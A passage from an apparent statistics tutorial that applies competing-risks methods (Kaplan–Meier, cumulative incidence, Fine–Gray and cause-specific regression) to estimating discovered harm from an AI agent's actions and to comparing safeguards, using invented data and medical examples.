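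The operator can sometimes judge in advance how much harm could go undiscovered because of the endings. *Fitting a shared frailty illness-death model to left-truncated semi-competing risks data* found that 90% of people who died without a dementia diagnosis had had a medical visit in the 60 days before death, and concluded that long gaps between the last visit and death were not a major concern in its data. But a medical visit may not include a dementia test, and a customer who logs in the day before closing an account may not have checked what the agent did.

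### When the audit misses harm

Audits leave some cases undecided. In Framingham, a panel reviewed medical and nursing records after participants died, but Staudt and colleagues still classed 524 of the 3,828 people as having died with inconclusive dementia status. Another 731 people (19.1%) had confirmed dementia. If all 524 had also had dementia, the share would have been 32.8%.

Suppose an audit of 100 closures finds 10 with harm, 70 without and 20 that the auditor can't resolve. The share with harm is then between 10% and 30%, and the corrected total is between 11.8% and 17.3%. Whether the total is above or below the Kaplan–Meier figure depends on the unresolved cases. Dropping them gives a share of 10 in 80, or 12.5%, and a corrected total that is also 12.5%. This assumes that the unresolved actions did harm as often as the resolved ones, which is doubtful if harm makes former customers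 unwilling to talk.

Auditors can also record "no harm" when harm occurred. If they find only half the harms and raise no false alarms, the true shares are twice the recorded ones. The 2% and 10% become 4% and 20%, and the total rises from 11.8% to 15.2%.

False alarms push the other way. Let *s* be the probability that an auditor recognises a real harm, and *f* the probability that the auditor reports harm where there was none. The share of audited actions with reported harm is then

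*r* = *s* × *q* + *f* × (1 − *q*), so *q* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

The model for missing diagnoses in the British dementia study had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, which correspond to *s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.05. If an audit with the same accuracy reported harm in 10% of closures, the true share would be 5.9%. The 2% reported among rollbacks would be below the 5% expected from false alarms alone, so the formula would give a negative share. The analyst should then set the share to zero and check whether the assumed false-alarm rate is too high. When harm is rare, having a second auditor review every reported harm could prevent many false alarms.

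To estimate *s*, the operator can mix in some actions whose harm has already been discovered, remove the discovery from the record, and count how many the auditors find. This estimate is probably too high, because already discovered harms tend to be easier to notice. If auditors find 80% of these test cases, they may well find less than 80% of the hidden ones, and dividing by 0.8 will then not raise the total enough.

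### Actions still under observation

The corrected total excludes undiscovered harm from actions still under observation at day 90. An estimated 34.3% of the actions have had no discovery, rollback or closure by then, and some of them may have done harm that someone will find later or never. The 65.7% upper limit also excludes these actions, and counting them all as harmful would raise it to 100%.

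The operator can estimate the harm still undiscovered by auditing a sample of the 180 actions still under observation on day 90. The audit gives an estimate of the share of these actions with undiscovered harm, which the operator multiplies by 34.3%. If the share is 5%, this adds 1.7 points and brings the total from 11.8% to 13.6%. That total estimates the share of all executed actions that did harm within 90 days, under the same assumption about short records.

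Auditing open actions also changes what the operator later observes. If the estimate counts discoveries by staff, it includes every harm they find in the audit, so a large audit on day 90 would make the hazard jump. Anyone extending the curve past that day should label these as audit discoveries, since they don't show how quickly harm comes to light when nobody is looking for it.

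## Is the risk in a world without rollbacks ever the right quantity?

The estimates so far describe an agent whose mistakes staff can often reverse. Someone may want to run the same agent where nobody can reverse them, for instance in an application without a restore function. The *net risk*, which is meant for such cases, is the probability that someone discovers harm by a given day in a hypothetical world where competing events do not occur.

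For staffing a complaints desk, the cumulative incidence is still the right figure. One minus Kaplan–Meier estimates the net risk, but it removes account closures as well as rollbacks, and a company without a restore function will still lose customers. For that company, the analyst can code the rollbacks as censoring and keep the closures as competing events. In the invented data, the discovery hazards are still 2%, 4% and 10%. The shares of actions with neither a discovery nor a closure just before days 10, 40 and 70 are 1, 0.98 and 0.549, so the estimate is

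1 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.04 + 0.549 × 0.10 = 0.114, or 11.4%.

| Question about the next 90 days | Coded as censoring | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| How often will people discover harm if nothing changes? | Neither | 8.5% |
| How often if rollbacks stopped but accounts still closed? | Rollbacks | 11.4% |
| How often if there were no rollbacks or closures? | Rollbacks and closures | 15.3% |

Like the 15.3%, the 11.4% assumes that the actions coded as censored were no riskier or safer than the rest.

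Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, explain why the coding depends on the question. They call an event censoring if it leaves the outcome of interest unknown. After a complete rollback on day 20, the operator knows that nobody will discover harm from the action in the actual deployment, but not what would have happened without the rollback. The rollback is therefore a competing event when estimating the 8.5% risk in the actual deployment, and censoring when estimating the 11.4% risk without rollbacks.

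Austin and colleagues call the hypothetical figure "of questionable relevance in many practical applications". Among their patients in hospital with heart failure, the estimated five-year risk of dying from cardiovascular disease was 36.8% by cumulative incidence and 43.0% by one minus Kaplan–Meier, which estimates the risk if patients couldn't die of anything else.

### The dispute over joint implants

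Medical researchers have argued about this choice for artificial hips and knees. Some implants fail and need another operation, called a revision, but many older patients die before that happens.

*Statistical analysis of arthroplasty register data* illustrates the case against Kaplan–Meier with five patients who have a new hip. Three have a revision and two die without one. Only 60% have had a revision, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 100%, which requires the last revision to come after both deaths. In a 20-year follow-up, *What can we learn from 20 year followup studies of hip replacement* reports that Kaplan–Meier overstated the risk of revision by 21% in patients younger than 50 and by 66% in older ones. It recommends that long-term studies of elderly patients account for deaths.

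Sayers, Evans and colleagues (2018), in *Are competing risks models appropriate to describe implant failure?*, reply that Kaplan–Meier correctly estimates a different quantity, the failure of the implant itself. They simulated 1,000 patients whose times of implant failure and death were independent and spread evenly over ten years. If nobody died, the share of failed implants would rise in a straight line to 100%. Kaplan–Meier recovered that line even after deaths had removed patients from the risk set. The cumulative incidence was lower, and with these settings it should reach only about 50%, because half of the patients die before their implant fails.

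Sayers and colleagues recommend the net figure for choosing between implants and for regulators trying to identify bad ones, since a hip does not become more durable when surgeons put it into older patients. They recommend the cumulative incidence for planning operations and for telling patients how likely they are to need one. Ranstam (2018), the statistics editor of the journal that published the paper, drew the same distinction in an accompanying editorial.

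Later work from the Dutch implant register mostly fits this division. *Population-based 10-year cumulative revision risks after hip and knee arthroplasty for osteoarthritis* was meant to inform patients and used cumulative incidence. Its ten-year risks ranged from 1.6% for men aged 85 to 90 with a cemented knee to 13% for men aged 50 to 54 with an uncemented one. *Salvage total hip arthroplasty after internal fixation compared with acute total hip* also reports cumulative incidence, but uses Cox regression to compare its two groups of patients, which Sayers and colleagues class as a method for net failure.

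There is little disagreement about who needs which number, but it is less certain that Kaplan–Meier measures the implant's own risk of failure, because that depends on deaths being independent of implant failure. Sayers and colleagues point out that when metal-on-metal hips failed in large numbers, researchers found no short-term rise in diseases such as cancer that might have increased deaths. This suggests that failing implants don't kill patients, but the two risks could still be related through age or health. Younger patients probably wear out their implants faster and are less likely to die. Surgeons may also avoid operating on someone who is very ill, even if the implant has failed. Separate estimates for each age group would account for age, but health is harder to measure.

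### Why more data can't settle the matter

Independence is even less plausible for rollbacks. Lindqvist's *Competing Risks* (2006) describes a close parallel in machine maintenance. A crew often replaces a part because it seems about to fail, so it is "clearly unreasonable" to assume that the replacement time is independent of when the part would have failed.

The operator's file can't show how strongly rollbacks are related to the harm that they prevent. Here are three explanations for the 300 rollbacks in the invented data:

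| Why staff rolled the actions back | Share that would otherwise have led to a discovery | Risk without rollbacks |
|---|---|---|
| They were tidying up harmless duplicates | 0% | 8.5% |
| They chose actions at random | 9.6% | 11.4% |
| They were good at spotting trouble | 30% | 17.5% |

All three explanations predict exactly the same file, because a discovery that a rollback prevented leaves no record. (The last column assumes that accounts continue to close as before.)

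Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that for any number of event types, a model with independent times can always reproduce the data, even if the true times are dependent. Kaplan and Meier had already pointed this out for losses from observation. A good fit is therefore no evidence of independence, however much data the analyst has.

Tsiatis also gave a pair of models that fit the same data. Let *X* be the time at which someone would discover harm if there were no rollbacks, and *Y* the time at which staff would roll the action back if nobody had discovered harm. In the dependent model,

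Pr(*X* > *x*, *Y* > *y*) = exp(−0.1*x* − 0.2*y* − 0.1*xy*).

The last term links the two times. In the independent model,

Pr(*X* > *t*) = exp(−0.1*t* − 0.05*t*²) and Pr(*Y* > *t*) = exp(−0.2*t* − 0.05*t*²).

At time *t*, both models give a discovery hazard of 0.1 + 0.1*t* and a rollback hazard of 0.2 + 0.1*t* among actions with no event so far, so they predict the same discoveries and rollbacks at the same times.

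Setting *y* to zero in the dependent model gives Pr(*X* > *t*) = exp(−0.1*t*), so the net risk by time 5 is 39%, compared with 83% in the independent model. In the dependent model, the actions that staff leave alone are riskier than the ones they roll back, so the discovery hazard among the remaining actions rises as rollbacks remove the safer ones. One minus Kaplan–Meier would estimate 83% in both models.

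Engineers sometimes replace independence with another assumption. Lindqvist describes one by Cooke, in which a maintenance crew is equally likely to catch a failure in advance whether the part would have failed early or late. The failures that do occur then have the same distribution of times as all the failures that would have occurred without maintenance. For agents, a similar assumption would let us estimate the delay before discovery but not the number of harms that staff prevented, since most actions would never have led to a discovery anyway.

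### How far off could the net risk be?

Some limits hold whatever the relationship between discovery and rollback. In 1976, Peterson showed that

cumulative incidence of discovery ≤ net risk ≤ probability of any event,

with all three measured at the same time *t*. The net risk equals the lower limit if no action with a competing event would have led to a discovery by then. It equals the upper limit if all of them would have. For the 1,000 actions, this gives the same range as for total harm without an audit, 8.5% to 65.7%.

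Limits this wide rarely help with decisions. *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves* (Slud and Rubinstein, 1983) narrows them by assuming a range for the ratio of two discovery hazards at any given time. The numerator is the hazard that actions with an earlier competing event would have had, and the denominator is the hazard among actions still in the risk set. Kaplan–Meier assumes that the ratio is 1, and Peterson's limits correspond to ratios of zero and infinity.

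Suppose the hazards after a rollback or closure would have been twice as high, at 8% on day 40 and 20% on day 70. A rolled-back action would then have had a 1 − 0.92 × 0.80 = 26.4% chance of leading to a discovery, which adds 79 discoveries per 1,000 actions. The 272 closures would add 54 more. With the 85 from the cumulative incidence, the total is 219 per 1,000, or 21.9%.

| Hazard after a rollback or closure, relative to remaining actions | Net risk by day 90 |
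|---|---|
| Zero | 8.5% |
| Half | 12.0% |
| The same | 15.3% |
| Twice | 21.9% |
| Unlimited | 65.7% |

Slud and Rubinstein tried this on 167 men from a prostate cancer study who had died of cardiovascular causes. They treated heart attacks as the event of interest and deaths from stroke or a blocked lung artery as censoring. At 51 months, the one-minus-Kaplan–Meier estimate was 69.0%. Peterson's limits were 56.9% and 82.6%, and ratios between a half and two gave a range of 64.2% to 74.3%.

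An operator has to justify the chosen ratio with evidence from outside the file. An audit can show whether a closed account had undiscovered harm, but a complete rollback leaves nothing to find, so reviewers would have to judge what the reversed change would have done.

Assuming a particular shape for the net risk can also narrow the range. Lindqvist gives an example in which all the hazards are constant, including the discovery hazard in the world without competing events. That hazard can't be lower than the observed one, because at the start no competing events have occurred and the two worlds are still the same. With the constant rates estimated earlier for the 1,000 actions, the net risk by day 90 would be at least 11.4% and could be almost 67.5%. Independence gives the 11.4%, so it is the most optimistic assumption in this example.

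### Weighting by the chance of being left alone

If the operator knows why staff roll actions back, it can correct for this with *inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting*, which gives more weight to actions that stayed in the risk set even though similar ones were likely to leave it. Young and colleagues describe the result as a weighted Kaplan–Meier estimate.

Suppose the 980 actions in the risk set just before day 20 are payments and file edits. Staff worry more about the payments and roll back 60% of them, compared with 15% of the edits.

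| | Payments | File edits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk set just before day 20 | 340 | 640 | 980 |
| Rolled back on day 20 | 204 | 96 | 300 |
| Observation ends on day 30 | 36 | 144 | 180 |
| Risk set just before day 40 | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Discoveries on day 40 | 12 | 8 | 20 |

The analyst estimates the net risk by day 40 in four steps:

1. Estimate each type's probability of staying in the risk set. A payment has a 40% chance of avoiding a rollback and then a 73.5% chance of still being under observation on day 40, or 29.4% in all. For a file edit, the figure is 85% × 73.5% = 62.5%.
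2. Divide 1 by that probability. Each remaining payment gets a weight of 3.4 and each remaining edit a weight of 1.6.
3. Apply the weights. The 100 payments now count as 340 and the 400 edits as 640, which restores the mix from before the rollbacks. The discoveries count as 12 × 3.4 + 8 × 1.6 = 53.6.
4. Use the weighted hazard, 53.6/980 = 5.5%, in the Kaplan–Meier product. With the 2% hazard on day 10, the net risk is 1 − 0.98 × 0.945 = 7.4%.

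The unweighted Kaplan–Meier estimate for day 40 was 5.9%, and the cumulative incidence was 4.7%. In this example, even one minus Kaplan–Meier is too low as a net risk, because it gives every remaining action the same weight although payments are riskier and most of them are gone. To continue to day 70, the analyst would multiply each weight by a further factor for the closures on day 50 and the short records that end on day 60.

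Slud and Rubinstein calculated how large this error can get, using five equal groups with different death rates. When 80% of people had actually died, one minus Kaplan–Meier was 69% if the groups with the highest death rates also had the most censoring, and 91% if they had the least. In their other examples, the error was noticeable only when censoring was heavy and strongly related to the risk of death, so an operator whose staff rarely roll anything back can probably skip the weighting.

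### What has to be in the file

Weighting works only if the file contains everything that affects both the chance of a rollback and the later chance of a discovery. Young and colleagues call this condition *exchangeability*. In the example, payments that staff rolled back must be no riskier than payments they left alone. If staff rolled back the suspicious ones, and those would have led to discoveries on day 40 at a rate of 24% instead of 12%, the true net risk would be 9.8%, but the weighted estimate would still be 7.4%.

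Some of these reasons arise only after the action. Suppose a monitoring program raises an alert on day 15 and staff roll the action back on day 20. The analyst needs the date of that alert and of any alerts on actions that staff didn't roll back. If alerts are logged only when someone acts on them, the analyst can't estimate how often staff leave an action in place despite an alert. The size of a payment, the agent's version and any risk score that staff could see must also be recorded for all actions, whether or not staff rolled them back.

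Every kind of action must also have some chance of staying in the risk set, a condition called *positivity*. If staff reverse every payment above $10,000, no such payment reaches day 40, so there are none to weight. If staff leave 2 out of 200 in place, each counts as 100 payments, and a single discovery can change the estimate a lot. Young and colleagues expect this problem in hospitals, where patients who have recovered almost always go home. The analyst can restrict the estimate to smaller payments, but it then applies only to those payments.

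### Could anyone carry out "no rollback"?

The third condition, *consistency*, requires a well-defined change to the world. Young and colleagues object that nobody can describe a treatment that eliminates all other causes of death, let alone carry it out. One can imagine keeping every patient in hospital, but this would be unrealistic for those who have recovered.

Rollbacks are easier to eliminate than deaths, since an operator can switch off the restore function, but the effect on discovered harm would depend on how people respond. If staff keep watching the agent, they will notice many of the same mistakes on day 20 and report them as harm instead of reversing them, so discoveries could rise far above 11.4%. If staff also stop watching, fewer harms may be discovered. Users who know there is no undo may check the agent's plans more carefully and prevent some of the harm. The 11.4% describes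 a world in which rollbacks disappear and everyone otherwise behaves as before, not any of these situations in particular.

The agent's tasks may change too. An estimate based on file edits and reversible payments is of little use for an agent that emails strangers, even if both agents use the same model. In *Competing Risks, Cause-Specific Hazards, Cumulative Incidence and Fine-Gray Models*, Chen (2019) cites a similar warning from Prentice and colleagues, who argued in 1978 that results from a population with competing risks can't be extended to one without them.

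Avoiding hypothetical worlds altogether can also mislead. Young and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer drug that instantly kills every patient through heart disease. Nobody who takes it dies of prostate cancer, so by cumulative incidence the drug looks perfectly protective. Likewise, an agent whose every action staff reverse within a minute would have almost no discovered harm, but it would be useless. Young and colleagues address this by also reporting the cumulative incidence of the competing event. For the 1,000 actions, that means reporting the 30.0% for rollbacks alongside the 8.5% for discoveries.

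A trial of high-dose estrogen in 252 men with prostate cancer shows why this matters. By five years, the estimated risk of dying from prostate cancer was 22% to 24% lower with estrogen than with a placebo, depending on the method, but the risk of dying from something else was 19% to 28% higher. In a hypothetical world without other causes of death, estrogen would have lowered the risk of dying from prostate cancer by only an estimated 2% to 9%. All of these differences could be due to chance. The last estimate also requires assuming that the few facts recorded at the start of the trial explain any link between the two kinds of death.

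Unlike cancer researchers, an operator can experiment with the competing event. For low-stakes actions such as renaming files, staff could mark the ones they want to reverse, and a program could pick a tenth of them at random and delay their rollback until day 90. As a random sample, the delayed actions represent all the marked ones, so each gets a weight of 10. This gives the risk without rollbacks, where "no rollback" means specifically that staff keep watching but the restore comes late. The operator would have to decide in advance whether a staff member's mark counts as a discovery. It also couldn't run the experiment on wrong payments or deleted customer records, because leaving those known mistakes in place for three months would be unacceptable.

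## How should two safeguards be compared?

An operator who runs an agent under each of two safeguards and keeps the one with the lower cumulative incidence of discovered harm can choose the wrong safeguard.

Suppose that under both safeguard A and safeguard B, people discover harm at a constant rate of 0.02 per month among the actions still in the risk set. Staff roll actions back at 0.02 per month under A and at 0.20 per month under B. The formula for constant hazards gives these results:

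| By month six | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm discovered, cumulative incidence | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| Rolled back, cumulative incidence | 10.7% | 66.6% |
| No event yet | 78.7% | 26.7% |
| Harm discovered, one minus Kaplan–Meier | 11.3% | 11.3% |

The discovery hazards are equal under safeguards A and B, so one minus Kaplan–Meier, which distorted the risk ratios in SAVVY's drug trials, shows no difference between them. By cumulative incidence, people discover harm from 107 of every 1,000 actions under A and from 67 under B. Whether the 40 fewer discoveries under B are an improvement depends on how the other actions ended.

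### Real gain or illusion

If the rollbacks were complete and came before any harm, then for every 1,000 actions, B prevents about 40 harms that people would have discovered under A. But staff roll back 666 actions under B, compared with 107 under A. That is 14 extra rollbacks for each discovery avoided, and most of the reversed work was presumably fine.

The equal discovery hazards also suggest, but do not prove, that staff under B are not good at picking out harmful actions. If they were, the actions they left alone should be safer than those under A, and the discovery hazard under B should be lower.

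Now suppose that the numbers in the table are the same but the competing events are account closures, and that customers leave ten times as fast under B because it keeps interrupting them with requests for approval. Suppose also that 15% of actions did immediate harm under both safeguards, and that closures were unrelated to harm and repaired none of it. By month six, people have discovered 107 of the 150 harms per 1,000 actions under A but only 67 under B. B looks safer only because more of its customers left before discovering the harm, and 83 harms remain undiscovered under B, compared with 43 under A.

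A safeguard can also look worse than it is. Suppose an operator starts sending customers regular summaries of the agent's actions. With or without the summaries, 10% of actions do immediate harm, and no competing events occur. Customers notice undiscovered harms at a rate of 0.10 per month without the summaries and 0.50 with them.

| Share of actions with discovered harm | Without summaries | With summaries |
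|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| Month 6 | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| Month 24 | 9.1% | 10.0% |

After one month, the discovered harm is four times as high with the summaries, although the agent has done the same damage. The higher figure is better here because early discovery leaves more time for repair. An operator could wait two years for the curves to meet, or compare the total harm sooner by auditing a random sample of actions under each safeguard.

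### Two kinds of regression

These examples assume that the safeguards handle the same kinds of actions. If B handles more payments, the operator needs a regression model, which compares the safeguards among otherwise similar actions. The usual choice is *Cox regression*, which assumes that

discovery hazard on day *t* = baseline hazard on day *t* × exp(*βx*),

where *x* is 1 for actions under B and 0 for actions under A. Further terms can allow for payments or the agent's version. The *cause-specific hazard ratio*, exp(*β*), is the discovery rate under B divided by the rate under A, among actions with no event so far.

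The analyst fits this model by coding rollbacks as censoring. The same coding inflated the Kaplan–Meier estimate, but it is correct here because the ratio compares rates among open actions, and a rolled-back action is no longer open.

*Fine–Gray regression*, which Fine and Gray introduced in 1999, applies the same kind of formula to a different rate, the *subdistribution hazard*. Austin and colleagues define this as the rate of the event among everyone who has not yet had it, including those who have had a competing event. A rolled-back action therefore stays in the risk set. *Analysis and design of randomised clinical trials involving competing risks endpoints* describes subjects who have had a competing event as remaining at risk forever, with an infinite time to the main event.

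Here are the two risk sets at month six, for 1,000 actions under each safeguard:

| At month six (rounded) | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions with no event yet | 787 | 267 |
| Actions rolled back earlier | 107 | 666 |
| Discoveries per month | 15.7 | 5.3 |
| Cause-specific hazard: discoveries divided by open actions | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Subdistribution hazard: discoveries divided by open and rolled-back actions | 1.8% | 0.6% |

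The cause-specific hazard ratio is 1.00 and the subdistribution hazard ratio at month six is 0.33. B has fewer discoveries because it has fewer open actions, and this counts as a lower rate in a Fine–Gray model.

Counting actions that can no longer lead to a discovery seems odd, and Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen (2020), in *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate*, acknowledge that most people find it unnatural. The advantage is a direct link to cumulative incidence. If the subdistribution hazard ratio has a constant value *θ*, then

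1 − *F*(*t*) under B = (1 − *F*(*t*) under A) raised to the power *θ*.

A ratio below 1 therefore always means a lower cumulative incidence. The six-month figures for A and B fit this formula with *θ* = 0.61, since 0.893 to the power 0.61 is 0.933. A cause-specific ratio below 1 does not guarantee a lower incidence, because the incidence also depends on the rollback hazard.

Putter and colleagues relate the two rates through the reduction factor, the share of the Fine–Gray risk set that has had no competing event. The subdistribution hazard is the cause-specific hazard multiplied by this share. The share starts at 100% under both safeguards and falls to 88% under A and 29% under B by month six. The subdistribution ratio therefore starts at 1.00 and drops to 0.83 after one month, 0.58 after three and 0.33 after six. The 0.61 is a kind of average of this ratio over the study period, so it depends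 on how long the study runs. Over 24 months it would be 0.26, even if neither safeguard changed.

### When the two ratios disagree

If B's discovery hazard rises from 0.02 to 0.03 per month and nothing else changes, the cause-specific ratio becomes 1.5, so harm is discovered faster among open actions under B. But B's cumulative incidence at month six is 9.8%, below A's 10.7%, and the corresponding subdistribution ratio is 0.91. An operator who saw only the cause-specific ratio would wrongly expect more complaints under B over the six months, and one who saw only the subdistribution ratio might wrongly think that B made the agent's actions less harmful.

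Austin and colleagues found a similar gap in their heart-failure patients. Among patients still alive, those with cancer died of heart disease at almost the same rate as those without, with a cause-specific ratio of 0.96. The subdistribution ratio was lower, at 0.82, but this doesn't show that cancer protects the heart. Cancer raised the rate of other deaths by 85%, so fewer of these patients lived long enough to die of heart disease.

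In simulated trials, *Competing Risk Analysis in Cardiovascular Outcome Trials* (2026) found that the Cox and Fine–Gray ratios differed more as the competing event became more common. If staff rarely rolled anything back under either safeguard, the two ratios would be nearly the same.

### Gray's test and the log-rank test

An operator who only wants to know whether a difference between two safeguards could be due to chance can use a simpler test instead of a regression model. *Introduction to Survival Analysis in the Presence of Competing Risks* (Morita, 2021) pairs the *log-rank test* with the cause-specific model and *Gray's test* with the Fine–Gray model.

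The log-rank test compares the number of discoveries under B with the number expected if both safeguards had the same cause-specific hazard. To calculate the expected number, the analyst goes through the discoveries in date order and counts how many actions are open under each safeguard at each discovery. With 1,000 actions per safeguard, both followed for six months, the expected and observed totals under B are both 67, so the test detects no difference between the hazards.

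Gray's test compares the cumulative incidences. When every action has the full six months of follow-up, this amounts to the same calculation with the rolled-back actions left in the risk set. The two groups then stay nearly equal in size, so B would be expected to have about 87 of the 173 discoveries. If the actions are independent, chance alone would produce a shortfall of 20 in only about two of every thousand comparisons.

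Both results are correct. Harm is discovered at the same rate among open actions, but for a smaller share of all actions under B. Gray's test can't adjust for payments or agent versions, though, because it handles only one factor at a time.

### Limits of Fine–Gray models

In the version of B with the higher discovery hazard, B's cumulative incidence is above A's for more than four months and below it from month five. A basic Fine–Gray model can't reproduce this crossing, because a constant *θ* keeps one curve above the other for the whole period. Bonneville, de Wreede and Putter (2024), in *Why you should avoid using multiple Fine–Gray models*, list crossing curves among the cases where cause-specific models should do better. An analyst can let *θ* change over time, but has to notice first that it does.

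The software may give no warning when an effect changes over time. In *Competing Risk Analysis in Cardiovascular Outcome Trials*, every Cox and Fine–Gray model ran successfully, even when the simulated treatment took a year to reach its full effect or stopped working after two years. Plotting the Aalen–Johansen curves next to the model's predictions is a simple check.

A Fine–Gray model is also awkward for questions about actions that are still open. Suppose an action under B has reached month three without an event. The two cause-specific hazards give a 4.4% chance that someone discovers harm from it in the next three months. The subdistribution hazard gives 2.4%, because it also includes actions that staff have already rolled back in its average. Putter and colleagues note that the analyst would have to re-estimate the reduction factor for every starting date.

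The best-known problem is that separate Fine–Gray models for each type of event can predict probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Suppose the baseline is B's six-month incidences of 6.7% for discovery and 66.6% for rollback, and large payments have a subdistribution ratio of 3 for discovery and 2 for rollback. The models then predict 1 − 0.933³ = 18.7% for discovery and 1 − 0.334² = 88.9% for rollback. The total is nearly 108%, although an action can have only one of these events first.

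Austin, Steyerberg and Putter (2021), in *Fine-Gray subdistribution hazard models to simultaneously estimate the absolute risk*, predicted the five-year risks of death from cardiovascular and other causes for 9,479 people who had been in hospital with a heart attack. For 4.9% of them, the two risks added up to more than 100%. These patients were older (85 on average, compared with 67 for the rest) and sicker, so both of their risks were high.

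They also proved that if a numerical feature with no upper or lower limit affects both events, the method will give a total above 100% for some value of that feature. When the feature raises both risks, both predictions approach 100% as it increases. When it raises one and lowers the other, the rising prediction approaches 100% faster than the falling one approaches zero. In one illustration, both baseline risks are 45% and the feature has a moderate effect on each. The total is above 100% for 38% of people if the effects are in the same direction and for about 5% if they are in opposite directions.

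A Fine–Gray model for discovery limits how much probability is left for rollback. A second model fitted separately for rollback does not account for that limit, so the two predicted risks can add up to more than 100%. Bonneville and colleagues recommend fitting a cause-specific model for each type of event and combining the hazards, which keeps the total at or below 100%. They would probably use this approach even when only one event matters. But they cite several medical comparisons in which the two approaches predicted about equally well. A single Fine–Gray model for discovery is a reasonable choice if nobody needs the risk of rollback.

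### Which result should decide?

Statisticians disagree about whether to use Fine–Gray or cause-specific models. Austin and colleagues recommend Fine–Gray models for predicting how often an event will occur, and suggest that cause-specific models suit questions about causes. For drug safety, *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* recommends keeping cause-specific Cox regression as the standard. Statistical Horizons, which runs statistics courses, argues in a post that Fine–Gray analysis is not valid for causal inference and can be completely misleading.

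That objection is sound if the question is whether B makes the agent's actions less harmful, because the ratio of 0.61 comes entirely from the rollbacks. But if the operator assigned actions to A or B at random, B did cause discoveries to fall from 107 to 67 through those rollbacks, and a complaints desk would have fewer complaints to handle.

The cause-specific ratio can also be misleading, even in a randomised comparison. By month six, staff have rolled back two thirds of the actions under B and a tenth of those under A, so the remaining actions in the two groups may no longer be alike. If staff under B had rolled back the riskiest actions, the ratio would be below 1 simply because the actions left under B were less risky.

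Poythress advises trial researchers to report both models and to state in advance which one will decide the trial's result, with a fallback in case that model fits badly. The same rule would stop an operator from choosing whichever ratio favours a safeguard it has already paid for.

### What to report

Latouche, Allignol and colleagues (2013), in *A competing risks analysis should report results on all cause-specific hazards*, argue that the two kinds of result only make sense together. They ask researchers to:

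- give the two ratios different names, since many papers call both of them "hazard ratio"
- report the cause-specific ratio for every type of event
- report the subdistribution ratios for the event of interest and the competing event
- check whether each ratio stays constant over time
- plot the cumulative incidence of every type of event
- explain how the results fit together.

The example covers 722 people over 50 with acute myeloid leukaemia who had a stem cell transplant after either intensive or milder preparatory treatment. The cancer could come back, or the patient could die from the treatment first.

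| | Relapse: cause-specific ratio | Relapse: subdistribution ratio | Treatment death: cause-specific ratio | Treatment death: subdistribution ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder vs intensive preparation | 1.56 | 1.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Advanced vs less advanced disease | 3.70 | 3.20 | 1.30 | 1.07 |

Patients given the milder preparation relapsed faster, but their rate of death from the treatment was half as high. More of them therefore lived long enough to relapse, which raised the subdistribution ratio for relapse to 1.83. A paper that reported only that figure would exaggerate the effect on the cancer itself and leave out the main benefit, the lower rate of treatment deaths.

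Advanced disease may have raised the rates of both relapse and treatment death, though the result for treatment deaths could be due to chance. So many patients with advanced disease relapsed first that the subdistribution ratio for treatment deaths was only 1.07. Patients were not randomly assigned to the groups, so other differences between the groups may explain part of these results. The cause-specific ratios for treatment deaths also changed over time, so the reported values are averages over time.

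For the two safeguards, the report would look like this:

| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B | Ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery rate among open actions, per month | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.00 (cause-specific) |
| Rollback rate among open actions, per month | 0.02 | 0.20 | 10.0 (cause-specific) |
| Harm discovered by month six | 10.7% | 6.7% | 0.61 (subdistribution) |
| Rolled back by month six | 10.7% | 66.6% | 9.7 (subdistribution) |

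The operator would add a plot of both cumulative incidences. The discovery curves separate slowly, from 2.0% and 1.8% after one month to 5.7% and 4.4% after three. The operator would also note that the cause-specific ratios are constant but the subdistribution ratio for discovery falls from 1.00 to 0.33, so 0.61 applies only to a six-month period. It could explain the result this way: "Among open actions, harm was discovered at the same rate under both safeguards. B led to fewer discoveries because staff rolled actions back ten times as fast."

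The 9.7 in the last row may look like the result of the second Fine–Gray model that Bonneville and colleagues warn against. In their 2021 paper, Austin and colleagues warn about predictions for individuals. They see no conflict between that warning and the advice to report everything, which they take to be about understanding what affects each event. Because there are only two groups to compare, the operator can take both incidences directly from the Aalen–Johansen estimates and could leave out the 9.7 without losing much.

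Latouche and colleagues also allow researchers to merge competing events when only one event is of interest, but this advice suits agents less well. An operator should keep rollbacks and closures in separate rows, because a rise in rollbacks may mean that B prevents harm and a rise in closures may mean that B hides it.

The report also needs an audit of the actions that ended early. If auditors find harm behind 2% of the rollbacks under each safeguard, the total of discovered and audited harm is 10.9% for A and 8.0% for B. If they find harm behind 10%, the totals are 11.7% and 13.3%, and A is the better choice. The totals are equal when the rate is about 7%. A also has about three times as many open actions, so the operator should audit a sample of those before choosing.

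## How precise is an estimate built on few harms and related actions?

The comparison of safeguards A and B assumed every rate was known, but an operator has only estimates. The 8.5% estimate for the 1,000 invented actions comes from 60 discoveries, and another 1,000 actions by the same agent would probably give a somewhat different figure. The size of the difference depends on the number of discoveries, the number of actions still open when they occur, and whether the actions are independent of one another.

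### The margin of error around 8.5%

The *variance* of an estimate measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample to the next, and the square root of the variance is the *standard error*. In large samples, about 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value.

The Aalen–Johansen estimate is a sum with one term for each discovery day, so its variance is the sum of the terms' variances plus twice the covariance of each pair. Chen, Hou and Chen (2018), in *Statistical inference methods for cumulative incidence function curves at a fixed point*, recommend a formula by Gaynor and colleagues that is fairly accurate even in small samples. If *A*ⱼ is the probability added on day *t*ⱼ, then

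variance of *A*ⱼ = *A*ⱼ² × [(*n*ⱼ − *d*ⱼ)/(*n*ⱼ*d*ⱼ) + *G*ⱼ]

covariance of *A*ⱼ with a later term *A*ₖ = *A*ⱼ × *A*ₖ × (*G*ⱼ − 1/*n*ⱼ).

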